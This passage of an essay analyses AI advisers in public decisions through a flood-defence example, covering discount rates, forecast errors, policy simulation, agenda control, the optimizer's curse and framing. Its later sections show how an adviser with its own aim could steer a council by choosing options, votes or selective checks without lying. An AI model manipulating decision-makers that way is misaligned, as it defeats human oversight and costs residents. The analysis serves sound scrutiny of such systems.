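|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 24.4 | 22.4 |
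| The town rebuilds the wall after 30 years | 27.3 | 33.1 | 22.4 |
| Flood damage without a project is a fifth lower | 9.8 | 11.5 | 14.9 |
| Leaving their homes costs families 4 million | 23.3 | 24.4 | 22.4 |

In the original calculation, the town has no wall from year 31, while the other two projects keep working for another 30 years. If the town would rebuild the wall at the same price, the wall ranks first, including at 6 per cent. The fall in flood damage changes the baseline. Some residents might raise their floors or move away without any help, and every project would then prevent less damage. The last row puts a price of 4 million on attachment to a home, which would be 20,000 per family if 200 families had to move. A survey could show what sum they would accept, but the council would still have to decide what to do about a family that refused any sum.

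An average can also hide how uncertain a benefit is. Suppose the wall's benefit of 3.5 million a year is based on a 1 in 20 chance each year of a flood that would cause 70 million of damage. If the true chance is 1 in 30, the wall's net present value falls from 24.4 million to 2.9 million. Even members who agreed on the odds might disagree about how much to pay for security, since one loss of 70 million would be much harder for the town to bear than 20 losses of 3.5 million.

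### What goes into a discount rate

The 3.5 per cent in the example is the British government's standard rate, after inflation, in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. It comes from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, with an added term for risk:

r = δ + μg + L

The first term, δ (delta), is a discount purely for waiting. μ (mu) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they become richer, and g is the expected growth in consumption per person. L allows for catastrophic risk. The standard values give 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5 per cent.

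Only g is a purely factual forecast, and its current value is out of date. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, point out that the current 2 per cent reflects growth between 1949 and 1999, and they recommend 1.5 per cent. They would raise μ to 1.25, leave δ at 0.5 per cent, and subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters is a reason to save more. That gives 1.875 per cent, which they round to 2 per cent after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines. They then add 1 per cent for the risk of an average project, to reach 3 per cent. The rate would fall for benefits more than 30 years away, as it already does in the current guidance, though the flood example uses a single rate for simplicity.

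The Treasury later announced that it would cut the rate to 3 per cent and give details in the budget of 28 October 2026, as WDEZ, an American radio station, reported. In the flood example, the cut would increase relocation's lead over the wall from 2.9 million to 8.3 million.

Freeman and Groom also want the government to stop recalculating results at other discount rates. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that officials can report undiscounted benefits year by year so that people can discuss fairness to later generations separately. A single official rate does stop a department from picking whichever rate favours its project, and it would stop an AI adviser from doing the same. But under this rule the town's council would not learn that the wall overtakes relocation at 3.8 per cent, a rate within the range that Freeman and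 Groom's own evidence allows. For an average project, that range runs from 1 per cent, if every parameter takes the lowest value they call plausible, to about 4.1 per cent, if every parameter takes the highest.

They would account for most other value judgements by adjusting the benefits, not the rate. Under their proposed welfare weights, an extra pound for one person counts about 2.4 times as much as it does for someone with twice the income. If households in the lower streets earn half the town's average and receive all the benefits, while average taxpayers bear the costs, relocation's lead over the wall grows from about 3 million to about 35 million. Freeman and Groom found that British departments use such weights inconsistently. Without the weights, a model that counts avoided damage in pounds will tend to favour protecting expensive houses.

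They also recommend that the value of services from nature should by default rise with incomes. If a third of the wetland's benefit came from wildlife and clean water, and the value of that third rose by 1.5 per cent a year, the wetland's net present value at a 3.5 per cent discount rate would increase from 22.4 million to 27.2 million, almost as high as relocation's.

### How accurate human forecasts have been

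These calculations all start from forecasts, and human forecasters have a poor record on large projects. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments of eight types, including roads, rail, dams and power plants, in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. It used the forecasts planners had made by the time of the decision to build. It counted construction costs only. It measured benefits in the first year of operation, such as the number of passengers on a new line, because data for a project's whole life rarely exist.

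Construction cost more than planners had estimated for every type of project, and the average overrun ranged from 24 per cent for roads to 85 per cent for dams. Forecasts of benefits were better, and were fairly accurate on average for bridges, buildings, power plants and roads. But new rail lines carried 34 per cent fewer passengers than planners had expected and cost 40 per cent more. The errors did not shrink over time.

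Errors in cost and benefit forecasts compound. A rail line with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2 and average errors in both forecasts would have an actual ratio of 2 × 0.66 / 1.40, or 0.94, so its benefits would be worth less than its costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester calculate that typical forecast ratios are 50 to 200 per cent too high, depending on the type of project, and call such analyses "worse than worthless" because they mislead decision-makers who think they are being informed.

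That conclusion goes further than the data. If the ratios in the flood example were 50 per cent too high, relocation's would fall to 0.97 and the wall's to 1.07, but the wetland's would still be 1.66. A project can miss its forecast badly and still be worth building. Flyvbjerg and Bester recorded how far the use of each project fell short of the forecast, not what that use was worth, so we can't tell from their data how many were mistakes. They also had both cost and benefit figures for only 327 of the 2,062 projects.

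They expect overruns among all projects to be larger than in their sample, since data on badly run projects are often hard to obtain. But they also acknowledge that their sample contains only approved projects. If governments prefer projects that look cheap, the approved ones will tend to be those with underestimated costs, even if every forecaster was honest. Similarly, if an AI adviser's errors were purely random, the option it ranked first would often be there partly because its estimate was too favourable.

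An error that affects all options equally can change the ranking too. If the wall, the wetland and relocation all cost 24 per cent more than estimated, their net present values at 3.5 per cent would be 14.8, 18.8 and 12.9 million, and the wetland would come first.

National records can differ a good deal from the global average. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5 per cent, but single projects ranged from 40 per cent under budget to 164 per cent over, and about a third came in up to 20 per cent under. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, published by strategy+business, reports that 91.5 per cent of the more than 16,000 projects in a larger version of Flyvbjerg's database went over budget, over schedule or both. That figure counts a project with a short delay the same as one whose cost doubled.

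An AI adviser's estimates should have to be more accurate than the planners' estimates after a simple correction. A town can make this correction by increasing each estimate by the average past percentage overrun for projects of the same type. This removes much of the average error but doesn't account for the differences between projects, which are large in the Dutch data. An adviser that could tell in advance which project will run 5 per cent over and which 80 per cent would give the council information that an average can't provide.

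This ability is hard to test. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 per cent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 per cent above the forecast. If a language model predicts those results today, its training data probably included them. A fair test on a new bridge could take ten years, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Developers could use projects that finished after the model's training data ended, but they would have to give it only the documents that existed when the government decided to build.

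### Searching two billion policy combinations

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than human forecasters did. It also cites evidence that the models are less reliable at predicting the behaviour of specific groups, especially marginalised ones. Predicting the result of an experiment is much easier than predicting the effects of a flood wall, because an experiment usually measures one effect over a short period.

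Barnett and colleagues themselves used language models to compare policies against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had earlier proposed 31 measures against political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to disclose any use of AI. Since a policy can include or leave out each measure, there are 2^31 possible combinations, or about 2 billion. The method gives each combination a score:

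F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. To estimate M, a language model takes three short stories in which the harm occurs, set about five years in the future, and rewrites them as if the measures were in force. OpenAI's model o3-mini then rates how severe and how widespread the harm is in both versions. The four researchers rated the costs themselves, on a scale from 1 to 3, and marked measures they considered legally or technically impossible. Public support came from survey answers.

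Scoring all 2 billion combinations would cost too much, so a genetic algorithm searches among them. It scores a set of random combinations, mixes the better ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats this until it stops finding improvements. One run took a couple of days and cost 60 to 180 dollars.

The weights changed the results greatly. With equal weights, the search recommended one or two measures, but when only the reduction in harm counted, it recommended 11 on average. In the runs that ignored cost, two-thirds of the recommended combinations included at least one measure that the researchers had marked as impossible.

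Barnett and colleagues see it as an advantage that users must state their priorities before the search begins. But the formula also contains a choice that a user who looked only at the weights would miss. It adds up the costs of all the measures in a combination but averages their public support. Adding a measure therefore always raises the cost, but it raises average support only if that measure is more popular than the average of those already included. The researchers did this so that the search would not simply select everything, but it favours short lists whatever weights the user picks for cost and support.

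To check o3-mini's ratings, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 Americans to rate 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how many people the harm affects and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 means perfect agreement. The model was fairly good at predicting how bad people would find a story. This agreement is no evidence that the measures would work, because a language model wrote the improvement into the story. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and they present the method as a proof of concept that researchers, not policymakers, have tested. A town could use something like it to find combinations of flood measures worth studying, but it would still need engineers to estimate how much water each one holds back.

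### Conditions for simulating people

Language models can also simulate the people a policy affects. In an agent simulation, many instances of a model each play one person, and the developers record what happens under different policies. The town might simulate the 200 families in its lower streets to predict how many would accept an offer to move.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) objects that such predictions are very hard to check. If the town builds the wall, nobody will find out how many families would have accepted the offer. An accurate simulation can also be dangerous. The paper gives the example of a model of immigrants' behaviour, which could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. In the flood town, a simulation meant to identify families who need help with moving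 could also reveal the lowest offer each would accept.

Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because the historical data used to build them may reflect past discrimination. Such a simulation should have a significant role in a decision only if its developers have checked it against the group's own reported experience, gathered data with the group's participation and disclosed what the model can't represent.

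The second precondition is that governments should not simulate people without their participation. Residents should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the interpretation of its results. The third is accountability, which requires an official record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The party that commissioned it should not control the validation, and people affected by the decision should have a formal way to challenge it.

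The third precondition would make sense for an ordinary spreadsheet too. Part of the second is harder to defend. Luo and colleagues want any difference between a simulation and a community's own account to count as a failure of the model, but people often mispredict what they will do, and residents who oppose relocation have a reason to insist that nobody would accept it. Barnett and colleagues' method meets the participation condition only in part. Members of the public proposed and rated the measures online, but they were not a representative sample of the people affected. Barnett and colleagues recommend such a sample, and a separate panel of experts, for any real use.

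Luo and colleagues also warn that simulations can turn political questions into technical ones. A council might spend its meeting on how many families would accept an offer and never discuss whether the town should ask them to leave. Members who can't question a simulation's assumptions have to defer to the modelling team and whoever commissioned the simulation. Once a result is in the official record, later modellers may calibrate their work against it, even if its first users knew it was only a rough guess.

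### How an AI adviser differs from a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet can contain just as many value judgements as an AI adviser, but each is in a visible cell, so anyone can change the discount rate from 3.5 to 6 per cent and see the ranking change. A language model instead has billions of numerical settings, produced by training, that nobody can read as a list of assumptions. If an official simply asks it which flood project is best, it may recommend the wall without having applied any particular discount rate. It will name a rate if asked, but that answer may not describe how it reached the recommendation.

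A town can avoid part of this problem by having the language model enter its estimates in an ordinary spreadsheet and letting conventional software do the calculation. The council's staff can then replace the estimate of 3.5 million a year for the wall with their own figure, although they might not notice if an estimate is bad. The council can set the discount rate and the welfare weights itself, without an estimate from the AI system.

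The wording of a request can also affect the output. An official who asks about "relocating residents" might get a different estimate from one who asks about "demolishing 200 homes", even if the project is the same. Barnett and colleagues reworded their instructions many times to bring the model's ratings closer to people's, which is a reasonable way to improve accuracy when there are human ratings to aim for. An official who wanted a particular project could use the same technique to get a recommendation for it. To prevent this, the town could fix the wording in advance, or run many versions and report the range of results. A narrow range would show that the estimate is stable, but the estimate could still be wrong.

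Consulting several AI advisers helps less than it seems to if they all run on the same model. Suppose the errors of n advisers have the same typical size σ (sigma) and a correlation ρ (rho) with each other. The typical error of their average is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The United Arab Emirates' system has 32 advisers. If their errors were unrelated, the average of their estimates would have less than a fifth of a single adviser's typical error. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would have 72 per cent of that error, slightly worse than the average of two advisers with unrelated errors. The advisers have different specialities and may rarely estimate the same thing, but a shared mistake about, say, population growth could still enter several of their analyses.

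Using models from different developers may reduce the correlation, though it is hard to know by how much. When Barnett and colleagues repeated their ratings with two models from Anthropic, the scores were consistently lower than o3-mini's, but the estimated reductions in harm did not differ significantly. This may be because all three models rated the stories well, or because they learned the same tendencies from similar texts.

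Human forecasters share errors too. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that planners in many countries underestimated costs for decades. An AI adviser trained on those planners' proposals may underestimate costs too, unless its developers also trained it on what the projects finally cost.

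## Who chooses the options

A council can vote only for projects that somebody has proposed. Suppose the flood town's council studies the wall, the wetland and relocation, finds no mistakes in the estimates and chooses the wall. The members chose freely and well among those three options, but they might have preferred a lower wall combined with a smaller wetland, which nobody proposed.

Choosing which options a report includes is a different power from choosing how it describes them. If the report understates the cost of the wall, a member can check the figure against a builder's quote. An omitted project has no figure to check, so a member can notice the omission only after thinking of the project or hearing about it from someone else.

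Somebody has to leave options out, because there are usually far too many to vote on. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe how their large flying club decided which aircraft to keep. Before the club met to vote, discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Plott and Levine concluded that, in some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, though they did not yet know how common those circumstances were.

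### A take-it-or-leave-it vote

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer gains when voters can only accept or reject a proposal. In their model, a public agency wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. If the voters reject its proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the agency can't change.

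Suppose a council of three is deciding how much to spend on flood protection. The members' ideal amounts are 20, 30 and 40 million, and rejecting the proposal leaves 10 million for repairs. Suppose also that each member minds overspending by a million exactly as much as underspending by a million. For the middle member, the fallback is 20 million too low, so she will accept a proposal of x million as long as it is no more than 20 million too high:

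x − 30 ≤ 30 − 10, which gives x ≤ 2 × 30 − 10 = 50

The member who wants 40 million also prefers 50 million to 10 million. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so a proposer who wants more spending can get 50 million by two votes to one, even though all three members would rather spend 40 million.

A worse fallback gives the proposer more power:

| Spending if the council rejects the proposal (millions) | Most that the proposer can get (millions) |
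|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 |

Romer and Rosenthal saw this as a problem for American budget reformers, who wanted federal programmes to justify their spending from zero every few years. If the agencies control the proposals, the threat of a zero budget could make legislators approve more spending than before. They also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

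If the members can amend the proposal, one of them can propose spending 30 million instead. That amount beats 50 million because the members who want 20 and 30 million vote for it, and it beats any lower amount because the members who want 30 and 40 million vote for it. The result is 30 million whatever the fallback is.

The limit is exactly 50 only if members mind overspending and underspending equally. Otherwise the limit moves, and Romer and Rosenthal show that the middle member may no longer cast the deciding vote.

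### The order of votes

When a council has several options or amendments, somebody also has to decide the order of the votes. Suppose the members can choose between relocation, the wetland, a plain wall, and the same wall with an expensive stone facing that keeps out no more water. They rank the four options as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Plain wall | Stone-faced wall | Relocation | Wetland |
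| Member B | Wetland | Plain wall | Stone-faced wall | Relocation |
| Member C | Relocation | Wetland | Plain wall | Stone-faced wall |

The chair first puts the plain wall against the wetland, and the wetland wins with the votes of B and C. Relocation then beats the wetland with the votes of A and C. Finally, the stone-faced wall beats relocation with the votes of A and B. The council follows the majority in every round and ends up with the stone-faced wall, although all three members prefer the plain one.

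*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that this problem is very general. When proposals differ in at least two ways, such as how much to spend on a wall and how much on a wetland, a series of majority votes can almost always lead from any proposal to any other. A chair who knew what every member wanted could in principle get the council to adopt any proposal by choosing which votes to hold and in what order. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

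In practice the chair has less power than that. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the chair's control would depend on members voting in each round for whichever proposal they preferred, however slight the difference. Moving a council far from the centre of its members' opinions would also typically take an impractically long series of votes, with proposals that differ greatly from one to the next.

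Members who know the agenda and one another's preferences can also protect themselves. In the example, C could vote for the wetland over relocation in the second round, knowing that relocation would lose to the stone-faced wall. The wetland would then win the last two rounds. British and American parliamentary procedure normally adds another protection by putting the status quo in the final vote, so the winner has to beat doing nothing. As Feld and colleagues note, the chair can then do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's case.

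Colleagues may not do much to stop a chair who uses this power. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which chairs arranged the order of votes in their own favour. The other members punished them only weakly, because the chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

### Whether these results apply to an AI adviser

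All these results assume a proposer who wants something, though not necessarily something selfish. Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that schools need more money. An AI adviser can also have a target that differs from the council's, even though it has no department to enlarge. It will tend to propose expensive projects if its developers train it to prevent as much flood damage as possible, and easily approved ones if they train it on how often the council accepts its plans.

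The adviser's aim also has to be stable. If it recommends a 50 million project on Monday and a 25 million one on Tuesday because an official reworded the question, it may cost the town money, but it isn't pushing the council in any direction. To get the full 50 million, the adviser would also need some idea of what the members will accept. A system that only minimised flood damage might propose 90 million, lose the vote and leave the town with 10. Training on past votes could teach it the limit, even if nobody intended that. The same records could help it meet McKelvey's requirement that the chair know every member's preferences, which was a demanding assumption for a human chair.

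The other condition is control over what the council votes on, which varies a good deal between arrangements. In decision support and in the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet system, people still put forward the proposals. The AI adviser comes close to being a monopoly proposer only when it proposes the plan itself, and even then most councils can amend the plan.

That right is less useful if nobody else can design a project. Romer and Rosenthal trace the proposer's power to "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives. A member who wants to spend 30 million needs a project that costs 30 million and estimates of its effects, and may have to ask the AI adviser for both. Staff who keep developing their own plans therefore help the council even if it never adopts one. If they have a 20 million plan ready, the fallback rises from 10 to 20 million, and the most that can pass falls from 50 to 40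 million.

An AI adviser could also have an advantage that Romer and Rosenthal's proposer lacks. In their model, the voters know exactly what will happen if they reject the proposal. The adviser may be the council's only source for what will happen if the members do nothing, and if it overestimated future floods, they would accept more spending.

In my view, the most worrying proposer at present is a person who controls the adviser. A mayor's office that opposed relocation could tell the system to leave that option out, and the members would receive a list that seemed to come from neutral software.

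### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An AI adviser with no aim of its own can still mislead a council about which option is best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose three projects are each worth exactly 20 million, and the adviser's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 million. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The council picks the highest, which is probably too high, and on average it will be about 28.5 million. The overstatement grows with the number of options:

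| Equally good options compared | Average overstatement of the best-looking one (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 39 |

These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and unrelated. The overstatement is smaller when the projects differ in true value. In a correction to their original results, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three equally spaced options. If the projects' true values were 10 million apart, the estimate for the best-looking one would be 5.4 million too high, and that project would be the best 73 per cent of the time. If they were 2 million apart, which is close to the gaps in the flood example, the estimate would be 8.4 million too high and the council would pick the best project only 42 per cent of the time.

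This matters for an AI adviser because it can invent and score many options with little effort. Suppose the town's engineers submit one design, and the adviser submits the best-looking of 100 it generated. If all the designs are equally good and all the estimates equally uncertain, the adviser's design will look 25 million better on average. This advantage shrinks if the designs share many parts, because their estimates will then share many errors. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the advantage would be about 12.5 million, still enough to decide most votes. The members therefore need to know how many designs the adviser considered, as well as the figures for the one it chose.

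The standard correction is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to move it further the less reliable it is. With normally distributed values and errors, the formula is:

corrected estimate = A + s² / (s² + t²) × (estimate − A)

A is the average value of similar projects, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and t is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimate. Any known bias has to be subtracted from the estimate first.

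Suppose similar projects were worth 10 million on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The adviser values an ordinary wall at 24 million with a typical error of 5 million, and an unusual new design at 30 million with a typical error of 15 million. The correction reduces the wall to 21.2 million and the new design to 16.2 million, which puts the wall first. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* describes the same problem among charities, where an uncertain option can "leapfrog" a better one. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the correction lowers the figures but does not change the ranking.

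Choosing the average is the hard part. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) objected that it isn't obvious where the starting assumption should come from, which is a real difficulty for an AI-proposed plan unlike anything a town has built before. Large companies have an easier time. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version of the correction at Meta for experiments on product changes, where the starting assumption comes from the data. A town may have only a handful of comparable flood projects to draw on.

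Selection can account for a large share of cost overruns. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) studied 5,610 highway projects in California between 2000 and 2014. The state had between one and 33 contractors' bids to choose from for each project, and it took the lowest in 86 per cent of cases. The projects cost 2.77 billion dollars, or 11 per cent, more than the winning bids. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute 67 per cent of this overrun to selection and 24 per cent to a general tendency to bid too low, with the rest unexplained.

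The split is uncertain (the range for selection is 49 to 82 per cent), partly because they had to estimate the general tendency from 131 projects with a single bid. In addition, the options were rival bids for the same job, not different projects. Even so, their result makes it more likely that selection explains some of the overruns Flyvbjerg and Bester found.

### How AI changes the variety of ideas

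The evidence is mixed on whether an AI adviser that can produce 10,000 designs widens a council's choice. It comes from studies of stories, toys and consumer products, not public projects.

AI can add good ideas. In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (2023), Karan Girotra and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from university students with 200 from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by asking consumers how likely they were to buy each product. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. A small town with one flood engineer might benefit a lot from such help.

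When many people use the same AI system, each person's work can improve while the work as a whole loses variety. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write a very short story. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1 per cent more novel than those of people who worked alone. But the stories also became more alike, with similarity 10.7 per cent higher in the one-idea group than among people who worked alone.

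In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments and found a larger effect. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6 per cent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with all the ideas from people working without it. Nine of the ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name.

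Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues got the opposite result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), an experiment with more than 800 people. Participants saw examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before suggesting an idea. Those who saw many AI examples produced a more varied collection of ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative. One difference is that these participants had to think of their own ideas after seeing a mix of AI and human ones, whereas someone using a chatbot can adopt its answer.

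For a single council, variety matters most within its own set of options. The flood town isn't harmed if 50 other towns receive the same plan, unless the plan is flawed and they all build it. But if the adviser supplies all five of the town's options, they may be five versions of one idea. The policy search by Barnett and colleagues had a similar limit, since it could only combine measures people had already suggested.

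### The illusion of opting

A council could also have many options and very little real choice. Ji (2026) makes this argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, using a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Opting, in her sense, means facing a transformative and often irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the alternatives it rules out. Someone can also enter a new future by drifting, through inertia or a series of small steps, or by converting, when coercion changes what they value.

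Ji argues that AI systems can keep the outward signs of opting while moving people towards drift or conversion. A system ranks some paths and describes one as realistic or responsible, and the person or group accepts it without examining that description. This can happen even with many options. Suppose the adviser offers the 200 families in the lower streets twelve resettlement packages, with different houses, payments and moving dates. The families can compare them for months, but every package assumes that they will leave.

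Before a system can generate options, it has to turn a broad aim into something it can measure, such as predicted cost for need or a score for merit. If the town's adviser measures safety by avoided damage in pounds, it may never generate an option whose main benefit is that elderly residents can stay near their neighbours. Checking the estimates for errors wouldn't reveal the omission, because they could be accurate and still leave out that benefit.

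Human staff preselect options too. Engineers who have built walls their whole careers tend to suggest walls, and the flying club's members had ruled out nearly every possible fleet before anyone voted. Ji accepts that teachers, families, institutions and markets always shape what people aspire to, but sees a special danger of AI in "algorithmic compression", in which a system turns many loose influences that people could still revise into one fast and closed path.

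I think the reply refutes any claim that preselection is new, but it doesn't settle whether AI makes preselection worse. A council's human sources often disagree. The flood town's engineers, environmental group and finance office each favoured different options, so each could expose what the others had left out. The council would lose that disagreement if one AI adviser replaced all three. An AI adviser working alongside them would add another source, and might propose something that all three had reasons to ignore.

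Ji's paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiment comparing AI with human preselection. It also gives no clear test for telling an illusory choice from a real one. One possibility is to apply the test of different values to the option set as well as the vote. If the adviser would still have offered twelve ways to move families to members who cared most about keeping them together, the list did not depend on the members' values. A list from the town's own engineers could fail the same test.

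The argument also suits some projects better than others. Ji is mainly concerned with decisions, such as choosing a career, whose value people can't fully know until they have lived with them. Leaving a neighbourhood for good is one of these, so families can't learn what life elsewhere will be like from an estimate of what they would accept. For these decisions, Ji wants AI systems to state which values they assume and which alternatives they make less visible, and wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions behind each recommendation. An upstream wetland changes few people's lives in this way, so a council choosing its size needs a good range of designs more than a theory of opting.

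## How presentation steers a choice

Even with a good set of options and accurate estimates, a council may vote differently depending on how the report presents them. Framing is the way a report selects, describes, orders and compares facts and options. Some kinds of framing are much harder for a reader to undo than others.

A report can describe the same estimate in different ways. If the flood town has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flood each year, the lower streets have a 95 per cent chance of staying dry next year. They also have a 79 per cent chance of flooding at least once in the next 30 years (1 − 0.95^30, if one year's weather doesn't affect the next).

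A report can also emphasise some true facts over others. In the original calculation, relocation has the highest net present value of the three projects, but it costs the most and has the lowest benefit-cost ratio. A summary could open with any of these facts, and a short one might leave the others out.

Finally, a report can present one option as the default or list it first. It might label the wall "the current plan" and the other two options "alternatives" without changing any figures.

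A member who changes her vote because the report put the same information differently has made a mistake, since she has learned nothing new. If she changes it because the report stressed relocation's cost, she may be right, because the cost matters. But she can work out the 79 per cent from the 95 per cent with a calculator, whereas she can't recover a fact that the report omitted.

### Framing effects among politicians and officials

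In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22 per cent chose the first. People tended to avoid the gamble when they read about lives saved and to take it when they read about deaths.

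Some psychologists doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and he found no framing effect when the text said "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had tried the same change in 2013 and still found a strong effect.

Experience in making public decisions does not seem to protect people from being swayed by how options are presented. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Whether options were described as gains or losses strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks. The politicians were also more likely than other citizens to stay with a policy presented as the status quo, and to keep spending on a project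 because of what it had already cost.

The officials who write reports for politicians have similar weaknesses. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and the British Department for International Development in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019). They found that framing affected officials' decisions and that officials interpreted data in ways that suited their political views. In a further experiment, discussion among officials seemed to reduce some of these biases.

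That last result is encouraging for councils, which debate before they vote. But discussion probably helps most when members arrive with different descriptions of the problem, and members who have all read the same AI adviser's summary start from the same one.

### Steering a council that makes no mistakes

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that an adviser can steer even someone who reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers apply to a council.

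Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed projects are good, and the council knows this. A good project gains the town 10 million and a bad one loses it 10 million, so the council approves a project if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the project is good. Without advice, it is only 30 per cent confident in each project, so it rejects them all. The adviser can tell the good projects from the bad ones, but its goal is to get as many approved as possible.

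If the adviser recommended all 100 projects, its recommendation would tell the council nothing, and the council would still reject them all. If it recommended only the good ones, it would get 30 approvals. It does better by recommending every good project and some fraction q of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommended project is good is then:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

A recommended project has at least a 0.5 chance of being good as long as q, the share of bad projects the adviser recommends, is no more than 3/7. The adviser can therefore recommend all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The council approves all 60, although it knows that half of them are bad. In general, the highest approval rate the adviser can get is the share of good projects divided by the confidence the council requires, here 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent.

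| What the adviser recommends | What the council believes | Projects approved | Bad ones among them | Net gain to the town (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only good projects | The truth | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Good projects and 3/7 of bad ones | The truth | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Everything | The truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | That the adviser recommends only good projects | 100 | 70 | −400 |

The second row leaves the town no better off than having no adviser, yet the adviser can produce this result without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses how to investigate and then reports the results truthfully. An AI adviser could similarly choose checks that every good project and three in seven bad ones would pass, then accurately report that a project passed.

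The result depends on three premises, which fit AI advisers to different degrees. The first is that the adviser follows a fixed rule about what to disclose and the council knows the rule. This is a lot to assume of a human adviser, who could promise to recommend only three in seven bad projects and then recommend a fourth. It fits an AI adviser better, because one version of a model with unchanged instructions will follow roughly the same pattern each time. The council's staff can measure that pattern by running the model on past projects whose results they know. If they don't, the council has to guess the rule, and the last row of the table shows how much harm a wrong guess can do.

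The adviser's aim must also differ from the council's. An adviser with the same aim would recommend only the 30 good projects. A different aim might come from its training or from an instruction by the official who runs it.

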